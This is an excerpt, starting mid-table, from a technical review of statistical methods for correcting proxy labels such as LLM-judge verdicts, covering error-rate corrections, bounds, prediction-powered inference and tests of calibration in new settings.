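| TPR | FPR | Proxy rate | Standard error of the corrected prevalence | Estimate if the assumed FPR is 2 points too low |
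|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 1.5 points | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 42% | 7.8 points | 18% |
| 52% | 48% | 48.4% | 40 points | 40% |

When the two rates are equal, the proxy rate is the same at every prevalence and the correction is impossible.

For small errors, overstating the FPR by one point lowers the estimate by (1 − θ)/(TPR − FPR) points, while overstating the TPR by one point lowers it by θ/(TPR − FPR) points. At a prevalence of 10%, an error in the FPR therefore shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the TPR. When the failure being measured is rare, most of the checking should go to cases where nothing went wrong, since these show how often the proxy raises a false alarm.

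### Bounds on prevalence

Ranges for the error rates give a range for the prevalence. Suppose 20% of cases have a positive proxy, the TPR is between 80% and 90%, and the FPR is between 5% and 10%. Raising either error rate lowers the corrected prevalence, so the extremes come from the two lowest rates and the two highest:

- highest prevalence: (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 20%
- lowest prevalence: (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%

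Econometricians call this partial identification. The data and assumptions together narrow the answer only to a set of values, called the identified set. With 1,000 cases, sampling error in the proxy rate widens the range to about 9.4% to 23.3%. A million cases would narrow it to about 12.5% to 20%, and only better knowledge of the error rates could narrow it further. Learning that the FPR is exactly 5% would raise the lower limit to 17.6%, compared with only 14.3% from learning that the TPR is exactly 80%.

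Bounds on the difference in prevalence between groups depend on whether the groups share the same error rates. Suppose the proxy rate is 20% in group A and 24% in group B. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, anywhere within the ranges above, prevalence is 4.7 to 5.7 points higher in B. If the groups' rates can differ within those ranges, prevalence is 12.5% to 20% in A and 17.5% to 25.3% in B. The difference (B minus A) could then be anything from −2.5 to 12.8 points, so we cannot tell which group has the higher prevalence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, advise assuming common error rates only where measurement errors are plausibly stable across groups. Health spending clearly does not meet that condition.

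### The bias at which a conclusion flips

Often nobody can defend a particular range for the error rates. A sensitivity analysis can then find the breakdown value, the smallest bias that would overturn the conclusion.

Suppose a regulator will act if prevalence exceeds 10%, and the proxy rate is again 20%. If the TPR is 90%, the corrected prevalence falls to 10% when the FPR reaches 12.2%. Even in the worst case, a TPR of 100%, the FPR would have to reach 11.1%. The analyst can therefore report that prevalence exceeds 10% as long as the proxy wrongly flags fewer than about one in nine negative cases. Critics can then focus on whether the FPR is that high, and a modest check of negative cases might settle that.

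The same calculation works for the two groups. If the TPR is 85% in both and the FPR is 5% in A, B has the higher prevalence unless its FPR exceeds 9.9%. This conclusion is fairly fragile, since the groups' FPRs could plausibly differ by five percentage points.

### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

When analysts can obtain some gold labels, they can estimate the error rates and account for the remaining uncertainty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for safety certification, where a developer must show that a model's failure rate is below some limit α. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least α, so rejecting it wrongly means certifying a model that should have failed. The test is designed to keep the probability of this error near 5%. Humans label a small random sample of answers, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger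 one. A positive label means a failure.

At a true failure rate of exactly α, the judge would flag a share α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. The model passes if the share of answers the judge actually flags is below

α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n_1 + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n_0 )

Here n_J is the number of judge labels, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human sample. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the judge's flag rate, TPR and FPR.

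In this example, the limit on the model's failure rate is 25%, and the judge labels 10,000 answers. Humans check 100 answers and find 20 failures. The judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 acceptable answers, so its estimated TPR is 90% and its estimated FPR is 10%. If the model's failure rate were exactly 25%, the judge would flag 30% of answers, but the model passes only if the judge flags less than 25%. The table converts this requirement into a failure rate and compares it with two alternatives.

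| Evidence | The model passes if its estimated failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| 10,000 judge labels, with error rates estimated from the 100 human labels | 18.7% |
| 10,000 judge labels, with error rates known exactly | 24.1% |

The judge labels barely help here because 100 human labels are too few to estimate the judge's error rates precisely. Feng and colleagues call the difference between known and estimated error rates the oracle gap. They also derive the exact condition under which the judge improves on human labels alone. When the true failure rate is 20% and the limit is the same, a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% fails this condition, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

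In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. When the judge was accurate, the test certified good models more often than human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average by its average error in the human sample, usually did better still, especially with poor judges. The test's main advantage is that it shows whether false alarms or missed failures are the problem. Its guarantee is approximate, because the chance of a false certification can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

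### Constrained maximum likelihood and the cost of a wrong constraint

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, the TPR and the FPR together by standard maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed counts of human and judge labels most probable. They add the constraint that the TPR and FPR must lie within ranges calculated from the human labels. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% probability given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. For example, if the judge caught 18 of 20 failures, the TPR must lie between about 78% and 94%.

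On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the constraint reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods, roughly the gain from 10% more data. Splitting the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce. The larger gain makes sense, since a judge is probably less reliable when it is less confident.

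A wrong constraint causes a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues derive its size for the simplest case, where the analyst fixes the TPR and FPR at single values. The table uses their formulas to give the typical error of the estimate (root mean squared error) in percentage points. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and the model has a failure rate of 10%.

| Human and judge-only labels | Error rates estimated freely | Both fixed at the true values | FPR fixed 2 points too low |
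|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10,000 | 2.35 | 0.47 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 and 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 2.20 |

A two-point mistake in the FPR removes nearly all the benefit of holding the error rates fixed with the smaller sample, and triples the error with the larger one. The same mistake in the TPR would bias the estimate by only a quarter of a point, because few answers are failures.

Ranges based on the current human sample are safer than fixed values because they adapt to the data and narrow as labels accumulate. But a 75% interval misses the true rate about one time in four, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover ranges estimated from the same labels that enter the likelihood. Taking the constraint from an earlier model or another task would be riskier, because that assumes the judge's error rates have not changed.

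### Three labellers and no gold label

Both methods for imperfect judges need some trusted labels. For concepts such as toxicity or the tone of a speech, perhaps no labeller, human or machine, is always right. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate error rates without gold labels, using only the pattern of agreement between labellers.

The method assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the labellers err independently. Then two labellers can agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. Write Δ for a labeller's TPR minus its FPR. The covariance between the labels of labellers 1 and 2, which measures how far they move together, is

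c_12 = θ(1 − θ) × Δ_1 × Δ_2

With three labellers there are three such covariances, and combining them isolates one labeller at a time:

c_12 × c_13 / c_23 = θ(1 − θ) × Δ_1²

The pairwise covariances show how informative each labeller is relative to the others. The three-way covariance equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × Δ_1Δ_2Δ_3, and comparing it with the pairwise covariances gives the prevalence, θ. Each labeller's overall share of positive labels then gives its TPR and FPR. Three labellers produce eight possible patterns of yes and no, whose shares add up to one, so there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns: the prevalence, three TPRs and three FPRs. The labellers must also be better than chance, since otherwise the same data would fit with yes and no swapped.

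Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, consider the better-than-chance assumption mild and independence the real difficulty. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an analyst uses three copies of one judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, and the true prevalence is 10%. The copies always agree, even when they are wrong, so the method estimates that all three are perfectly accurate and that prevalence is 26%, the share of cases they flag.

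### How correlated language models' errors are

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Part of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, but errors that several models make for this reason still violate the independence assumption.

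Dell and Rambachan tested directly whether labelling errors were independent in two political datasets, using human labels as the standard. For each pair of models or prompts, they compared the observed combinations of labels with those expected under independence, and calculated how large a difference could arise by chance. When one model labelled the policy area of congressional bills with two different prompts, the difference was three to six times that limit, and for the tone of immigration speeches it was eight to twenty times. Errors were also strongly correlated across different models.

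Labellers' answers can be correlated across questions even when their random variation on each question is independent, because the same questions are hard for all of them. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) asked eight model-based labellers the same 20 questions 100 times each. Their random variation from call to call was independent on all but one question, and one exception in 20 is expected by chance. This doesn't establish the independence that Dawid and Skene's method needs, which must hold among all cases with the same true label, both easy and hard.

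*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) suggests making the assumption more plausible by using models from different families, comparing only cases with similar recorded features, and sorting labellers into at least three groups, so that errors may be correlated within a group but not between groups. Comparing cases of similar difficulty addresses the cause that *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* identifies. Using different families probably helps less, because Kim and colleagues found that errors are strongly correlated across developers.

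Correlated errors can badly distort the estimates, as the toxicity data that Chen and colleagues analyse show. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 responses, of which experts judged 65% toxic. Given the models' individual error rates, all three would have missed 4.5% of the toxic responses if they had erred independently, but they missed 14.2%. All three wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless responses, compared with 0.3% expected under independence. Applying the three-labeller formulas to the published frequencies gives a prevalence of about 51% and a TPR for GPT-4 of 97%, while its TPR against the experts was 79.5%. These errors cannot be detected from the three models' labels alone, because seven unknowns can fit seven facts perfectly even when the independence assumption is false.

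### Bounds that allow correlated errors

Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption. They prove that without any restriction on the labellers' accuracy, the data are consistent with every prevalence from 0% to 100%, however many labellers there are, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth. This range does not narrow if we assume only that truly positive cases receive at least as many positive labels on average as truly negative ones, since the labels could still contain no information.

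Minimum standards of accuracy do help. If a labeller's TPR is at least a, the positive labels must include at least a share a of the true positives, so q ≥ aθ. If its FPR is at most f, then q ≤ θ + f(1 − θ). Together these give

(q − f) / (1 − f) ≤ θ ≤ q / a

These bounds hold for each labeller separately, so it does not matter how the labellers' errors are related. The analyst can calculate the bounds for every labeller and keep only the values that satisfy all of them.

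GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. With a TPR of at least 79.5% and an FPR of at most 12.9%, prevalence lies in the range 49.7–70.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates widens this range to 46.8–74.4%. Both ranges contain the true prevalence of 65%. Adding the two weaker models did not narrow the range, even when Chen and colleagues used the full pattern of the three models' answers. Using only the number of positive votes for each response widened the first range to 34.8–73.1%.

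The bounds are wide partly because they allow GPT-4 to be much better than measured, with a TPR of up to 100% or an FPR of zero. An analyst who can also defend an upper limit for the TPR and a lower limit for the FPR should use those limits to narrow the bounds. Treating the two measured rates as exact in the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate of 65%.

The analyst can also assume a limit on the correlation itself. Dell and Rambachan describe a version of the approach that uses public benchmarks, where the right answers are known, to measure how often two models err together. The analyst assumes that the correlation in the new task exceeds the benchmark level by at most some amount and calculates the resulting bounds. The breakdown value is the smallest amount at which the conclusion fails. This seems a sensible compromise between assuming independence, which is false, and allowing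 unlimited correlation, which is too pessimistic. But benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions and coding problems, and errors may be more or less correlated on a task such as judging the tone of speeches.

### Whether human labels deserve to be the standard

The toxicity data also suggest that a single human label is a weak gold standard. Three human annotators agreed with the experts' final verdict on 83.6%, 83.7% and 85.7% of responses, and GPT-4, now an old model, agreed on 82.2%. The comparison may favour the human annotators, since the final verdicts also came from humans.

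Errors in the gold label can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are real failures and a judge identifies every one correctly, but human checkers mislabel 10% of answers in each direction. The checkers flag 90 real failures and 90 acceptable answers, so the perfect judge appears to catch only half of the failures when measured against their labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using error rates measured this way, then changes the judge's estimate from the correct 10% to 18%. When failures are rare, even careful checkers can create this problem.

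There are still good reasons to start from human labels. A language model's labels depend on choices, such as the model and the prompt, that a definition of the concept does not settle. In the data on congressional bills, changing the model or prompt altered the size of estimated relationships and sometimes reversed their sign. Dell and Rambachan cite Baumann and colleagues, who replicated labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that a few rewordings of the prompt could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant. If researchers defined toxicity as whatever a particular model flags, the definition would change with each new model, and two teams using different models would be studying different things. Agreement between models does not solve this problem, because their errors are correlated.

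Dell and Rambachan argue that the standard should be an explicit set of criteria, whoever or whatever applies it. They favour a small sample that experts label under close supervision, with written rules and a procedure for settling borderline cases. Human labels are useful because others can check them against the rules, but a scientific instrument or an administrative record may be a better standard. Practice often falls short of this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found eight labelling tasks in six papers for which the researchers reported no validation of the model's labels.

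The case for human labels also depends on the question being asked. If a company wants to know which answer its users prefer, the users' verdicts are the gold label by definition. If it wants to know whether a program works or a medical claim is true, a human verdict is a proxy, and a capable model may be more accurate. For a concept such as toxicity, people disagree partly because some label carelessly and partly because they understand the word differently. More careful labelling can reduce the carelessness, but someone still has to choose a definition.

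## Correcting proxy labels with a small gold sample from the target population

If experts can label even a small random sample of the target population, an analyst no longer has to know the proxy's error rates. The analyst uses the gold sample to estimate the proxy's average error, then subtracts it from the average proxy label over all cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians have long used the version for averages, which they call the difference estimator.

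### How the correction works

Suppose n cases from the target population have both labels, and N further cases have only the proxy label S. The estimate of the average gold label is

θ̂ = (average of S over the N cases) + (average of Y − S over the n gold cases)

In the invented table at the start, experts would accept 40% of system A's answers and Judge 1 accepts 55%. Judge 1 marks 10,000 answers and accepts 5,500. On another 200 answers, the experts accept 84 (42%) and the judge accepts 113 (56.5%). The judge's acceptance rate is 14.5 points too high on these 200, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 14.5 = 40.5%.

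If both samples are random draws from the target population, the expected value of the average S is E_Q[S], and that of the average residual is E_Q[Y] − E_Q[S]. The E_Q[S] terms cancel when the two are added, so the expected value of the estimate is E_Q[Y], whatever errors the proxy makes. Even a proxy that assigned labels by coin toss would leave the estimate correct on average, though less precise.

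Rearranging the formula shows what the proxy contributes:

θ̂ = (average of Y over the gold cases) + (average of S over the N cases − average of S over the gold cases)

The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 42%. The judge accepted 56.5% of the gold sample but only 55% of the other answers, so the gold sample probably contained slightly better answers by chance. Subtracting this 1.5-point difference lowers the estimate to 40.5%. The estimate is still based on the experts' labels, and the proxy only corrects for chance in which answers the experts received.

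The proxy must not have been trained on the gold sample. A model usually makes smaller errors on its own training data, so the gold sample would understate its errors elsewhere. An analyst could train on half of the gold labels and use the other half for the correction, but then each task gets only half the labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) instead divides the gold sample into parts and rotates which parts are used for training and which for correction. Every gold label is used for both tasks, but never to correct a model trained on it. The resulting intervals were consistently narrower than those from a single split.

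### Variance and the tuned version

The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

The estimate from gold labels alone has variance Var(Y)/n. When N is large, the correction improves precision if the residual Y − S varies less than Y.

Suppose the experts accept 40 of every 100 answers, and Judge 1 accepts 38 of those 40 and 17 of the other 60. Then Var(Y) is 0.24 and Var(Y − S) is 0.1675. With 200 gold labels, using the judge reduces the margin of error of a 95% interval from 6.8 points to 5.8. With a worse judge, Y − S could vary more than Y, and using that judge would widen the interval.

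Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the proxy a weight λ:

θ̂ = (average of Y over the gold cases) + λ × (average of S over the N cases − average of S over the gold cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also points out for evaluation metrics. The variance is smallest at

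λ = Cov(Y, S) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)]

For Judge 1 this is 0.63, which moves the estimate to 41.0% and reduces the margin of error to 5.2 points. In practice the analyst estimates λ from the data. In large samples the tuned estimate is never less precise than one based on gold labels alone, but a very small gold sample gives a poor estimate of λ.

Simulations in the same paper, where the proxy was the gold label plus random noise, show why tuning matters. When the noise had the same variance as the gold label, the residuals did too, so the original method offered no gain over gold labels alone. The formulas imply that tuning halves the variance of the estimate in this case. When the noise had twice the standard deviation of the gold label, the original method had about four times the variance of gold labels alone. The tuned version gave the proxy a small weight and did about as well as gold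 labels alone.

### How many gold labels a proxy saves

With unlimited proxy labels, we know the average of S exactly, so only the gold sample contributes variance:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y − λS)/n = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)] / n

The best weight is now Cov(Y, S)/Var(S). Substituting it gives

Var(θ̂) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the gold and proxy labels in the target population. Each gold label is therefore worth 1/(1 − ρ²) gold labels used alone.

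| Correlation ρ | Value of each gold label | Gold labels that replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.7 between proxy and gold labels only about halves the number of gold labels needed. Reducing that number by 90% requires a correlation of about 0.95. A constant error in the proxy labels does not reduce the saving, since adding the same amount to every label leaves the correlation unchanged.

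The number of proxy labels matters much less than their quality. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for the effective sample size when proxy labels are limited. With 250 gold labels in a dataset of 5,000 cases and a correlation of 0.7 between proxy and gold labels, the effective sample size is about 470. Unlimited proxy labels would raise it only to 490.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on datasets where they could hide most of the gold labels. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without it. For a question about protein structure, AlphaFold's predictions reduced the number of labels needed from 799 to 316. The reduction was smaller for the median expression of a gene (764 labels instead of 900) and for the effect of income on health insurance (5,569 instead of 6,653). In every application,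 treating the predictions as gold labels gave an interval that missed the true value.

The same formula also gives the sample size an evaluator needs. Estimating system A's acceptance rate to within three points takes about 1,020 expert verdicts alone, or about 580 if unlimited verdicts from Judge 1 are also available. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as gold labels when planning a study will collect too small a sample.

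### The factor-of-two limit for judges

The saving in gold labels depends entirely on ρ, and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ cannot be very high when a judge grades a model at least as good as itself. They consider yes-or-no labels, a random gold sample and any number of extra verdicts from the judge. They prove that no unbiased estimator using only these labels has a lower variance than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, so a limit on ρ limits the saving from every such estimator.

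Let b be the share of the model's answers that are truly correct, and r the judge's agreement with the gold label on those answers. The theorem is

if 0.5 ≤ r ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, using the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed. When the judge grades yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, r is its own accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

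The condition r ≤ b is less unusual than it may look. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the gold label at rate b, so the condition holds for any judge that is right no more often than that. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The most useful judge with 90% agreement rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each gold label used with the judge is worth 1.8 gold labels used alone. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible value under this condition approaches 2.

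The limit applies even to a judge with 99% agreement if the model is at least 99% accurate. A judge with a high agreement rate may also save no gold labels at all. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the gold labels on about 90% of answers and the judge has no bias. The verdicts are still worthless, because an evaluator needs gold labels to find out that the bias is zero, and this takes as many labels as measuring the model's accuracy directly.

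Dorner and colleagues then measured the correlations on two benchmarks. On MMLU, the leading models of the time graded other models. Adding their proxy labels to the gold labels raised the effective sample size by less than 100%, and often much less, except when a leading model graded the far weaker Llama-2 7B. The gain stayed below 100% even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama-3 70B. On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers to the same prompt. The gain approached 100% for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. Earlier applications of the method to language models found similar gains, rarely above 50% and always below 100%.

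Most ways to do better change the judge's task. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge can be more reliable than the model it grades. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's errors could in principle make each gold label as useful as eight. Judges are therefore more useful for testing cheap, weak models than the best new ones.

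Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict also helps. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama-3.1 405B assigned to each answer, this further reduced the number of gold labels needed in every comparison. Each gold label was worth slightly more than two used without the judge when evaluating Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but less than two when evaluating the stronger Claude 3.5. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses the probabilities of all possible labels. On wine ratings, forest types and the politeness of messages, this gave narrower intervals than methods that use a single predicted value.

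Evaluating models stronger than the judge still takes roughly the usual number of gold labels. Suppose two models have true scores of 90% and 92%. An evaluator needs about 1,570 expert verdicts on each model to reduce the margin of error on the difference to two points. A judge no more accurate than either model can reduce this to about 790 each at best. That saving is worthwhile, and the correction also removes the bias that can reverse a ranking. But the method saves the least on the strongest models, for which expert verdicts tend to be most expensive.

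### Where the gold sample must come from

The proof that the estimate is unbiased uses one assumption about the data: both samples come from the target population. If the gold sample comes from a source population instead, the bias is

E_P[Y − S] − E_Q[Y − S]

In the earlier infection example, the test's average residual was zero in the source population but −8 points in the target population. An analyst who corrected the target figure with gold labels from the source would subtract nothing and still report 18% instead of 10%.

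Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to gold labels from a source population, but must assume either covariate shift with a known density ratio or label shift. They used the label-shift version to count plankton in images from 2014 with gold labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. The interval contained the count from hand-labelled images, so the assumption was good enough in this case. They would not have needed the assumption if they had used a random gold sample from 2014.

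Even within the target population, it matters which cases receive gold labels. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 posts as breaking a platform's rules. Of the flagged posts, 700 break the rules, and so do 450 of the other 9,000, so the true share is 11.5%. The platform sends only flagged posts to its experts, who conclude that 30% of the flags are wrong. Removing those flags lowers the estimate from 10% to 7%, further from the true share. Checking more flagged posts only makes the platform more confident in 7%, because the violations the classifier missed are all among the unflagged posts.

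The experts don't have to check every kind of post equally often. Suppose they check a random 100 of the flagged posts (one in 10) and 180 of the others (one in 50). They find 30 wrong flags and 9 missed violations. Each wrong flag stands for 10 and each missed violation for 50, so the estimated number of violations is

1,000 − 30 × 10 + 9 × 50 = 1,150

which is the correct 11.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 8.5% to 14.5%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of missed violations. Without the weights, the average residual over the 280 checked posts would be −7.5 points, and the estimate would be 2.5%.

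In general, the analyst divides each residual by π, the probability that the case received a gold label. This works if the analyst knows π and it is above zero for every case. Dell and Rambachan warn that social scientists who study rare topics often give some texts no chance of being labelled, because they label only texts that contain certain keywords. A language model's errors probably depend on the words in a text, so the analyst can learn little from the labelled texts about errors in the rest. If nobody recorded the probabilities, as when doctors decide whom to test, the analyst has to estimate them and assume that the recorded features explain who was tested.

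Unequal labeling probabilities can also make the estimate more precise, and the best plan is to label cases more often where the residual is likely to be large. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this with several predictors of different cost. For each case, their method chooses which predictors to run and the probability of sending the case to an expert. The intervals were often narrower than with a single predictor, but the gains depended on the predictors' costs and errors. Dell and Rambachan suggest using disagreement between several models as a sign that a case is hard. This is reasonable, but models often share mistakes, so cases where they agree still need some chance of being labeled.

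### Congressional bills and the choice of model

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show how much difference a gold sample can make in research. They used four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, to assign 10,000 bills from the US Congress to policy areas based on each bill's short description. They varied the prompt by, for example, changing the reply format, giving the model a persona, telling it to think step by step or adding worked examples. For each combination of model and prompt, they estimated how a bill's topic was related to its sponsor's party and voting record and to the chamber where it began.

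The estimates varied widely between combinations. In one example, five models labelled financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, and the researchers related these labels to later stock returns. Even the sign of the estimated relationships changed across the two applications. Without gold labels, a researcher cannot tell which combination is right.

An accurate model can give an estimate the wrong sign if its errors are related to the variable under study. Suppose 10% of Democrats' bills and 8% of Republicans' bills concern health. A model finds all of these but also wrongly labels 1% of all Democrats' bills and 4% of all Republicans' bills as health bills. It is right on at least 96% of each party's bills, but its labels give 11% for Democrats and 12% for Republicans, so the estimated gap is −1 point when the true gap is 2. The error in the gap is the difference between the two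 error rates, 1 − 4 = −3 points. The researcher can estimate this difference from a random gold sample of both parties' bills and subtract it, which gives −1 − (−3) = 2. Ludwig and colleagues do the same for regression in general. They regress the model's errors on the sponsor's characteristics in the gold sample and subtract the resulting coefficient from the original one.

The correction could be tested because trained annotators had already labelled all the bills. Each of 1,000 rounds used a sample of 5,000 bills, with the annotators' labels revealed for 250 of them. Using the models' labels directly gave substantially biased estimates for most combinations of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, and the 95% intervals often contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. After the correction, the estimates were reliably unbiased and the intervals had roughly the right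 coverage, whichever model and prompt produced the labels. The corrected estimates also had a lower average squared error than estimates from the 250 gold labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 gold labels.

The gold labels were a random sample of the same bills, so this test involved no shift between populations. Removing the bias also does not guarantee a clear answer. In the invented health example, 250 gold labels among 5,000 bills, split equally between the parties, would give a margin of error of about 4 points on the corrected gap, compared with about 7 using gold labels alone. Both margins are too wide to establish the sign of a two-point gap, and labelling another million bills with the model would barely help.

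Ludwig and colleagues therefore describe a language model's labels as a way to amplify a gold sample, not a substitute for one. The variance formula supports this description, because the variance cannot fall below (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n however many proxy labels an analyst collects. Unless the proxy is perfectly correlated with the gold label, lowering this limit requires more gold labels, and without any gold labels the proxy cannot be corrected.

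## Testing whether a proxy is still valid in a new setting

Collecting enough gold labels to correct a proxy in every new setting is expensive, so analysts would rather learn the relation between proxy and gold labels once and reuse it. This is safe only if the relation still holds for the new model, month or group of users. A small gold sample from the new setting can test that if it is large enough to reveal the errors that matter.

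### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose such a test for language model judges in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They start with a calibration, a function f that predicts an answer's gold label from the judge's score S. They learn f from one system's answers, some of which have gold labels. The version they recommend also uses the answer's length, X. This method is the surrogate index with the judge's score as the surrogate. The judge then scores a new system's answers, and the average of f(S, X) over those answers estimates the system's average gold label.

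If Q describes the new system's answers, the error of this estimate is

E_Q[Y] − E_Q[f(S, X)] = E_Q[Y − f(S, X)]

The estimate is correct on average exactly when the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 gold labels for each new system and testing whether the mean residual differs significantly from zero. If it does, the analyst should either recalibrate for that system or not report its absolute score.

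This condition is weaker than statistical surrogacy in Prentice's sense, which requires answers with the same score and features to have the same distribution of gold labels, whichever system wrote them. The mean-residual condition only requires the errors to average to zero, so large errors can cancel. Suppose the calibrated scores are 0.1 too low on factual questions and 0.1 too high on requests for advice, and users ask for each equally often. The mean residual is zero and the system passes. If 80% of questions later concern advice, the system's average score will be 0.06 too high.

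Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter check that divides the answers into ten groups by score and tests the residual in each. It would find errors related to the score, but it would miss the problem with advice if both kinds of question receive similar scores.

### Five systems and the same prompts

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Landesberg and Narayan learned the calibration from the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. They then applied it to the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the gold labels. The experiment therefore tests how well a cheap model can reproduce the scores of a better model, rather than those of humans.

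When the analysis treated the judge's raw scores as gold labels, the 95% intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. With calibrated scores, but without accounting for the uncertainty in the calibration, the intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan added the average residual from the gold sample and relearned the calibration in each of many random resamples. The coverage figures exclude the deliberately bad system. The raw scores were much better for ranking, putting 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 94% for calibrated scores that accounted for length.

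Three of the four new systems passed the mean-residual test. The fourth, which was deliberately bad, failed because the calibrated judge scored it far too high, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a 0-to-1 score scale. The judge still ranked it last, so the ranking could be used despite the unusable score.

All five systems answered the same prompts, so comparing the prompts would have shown no shift. The relation between S and Y failed because the new system wrote a different kind of answer. The relation can also fail when a judge grades its own output. GPT-4o mini had a mean residual of −0.065 when it judged its own code.

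Reweighting the old system's answers to resemble the new system's avoids generating new answers, but in this experiment it ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. For the systems that differed from the original, overlap was poor, since fewer than half of the old answers were of a kind they would typically write. The effective sample size was misleadingly high for these systems because a step that evened out the weights had raised it from under 1% to over 80% of the real sample size.

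A calibration also depends on comparability, so it fails under label shift. In a separate test on pairs of answers, the first answer was better about 51% of the time. A calibration learned from data where the first answer won only 30% of the time gave estimates 0.14 too low, and one learned where it won 70% of the time gave estimates 0.14 too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which relies on stable error rates, had an average error below 0.007. When the two datasets had the same share of wins, calibration had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

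### What a small gold sample can detect

A gap of 0.31 is easy to find. To see what else the test would find, suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3. For an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of gold labels needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3/δ)²

| Mean residual | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 70 |
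| 0.05 | 280 |
| 0.02 | 1,760 |

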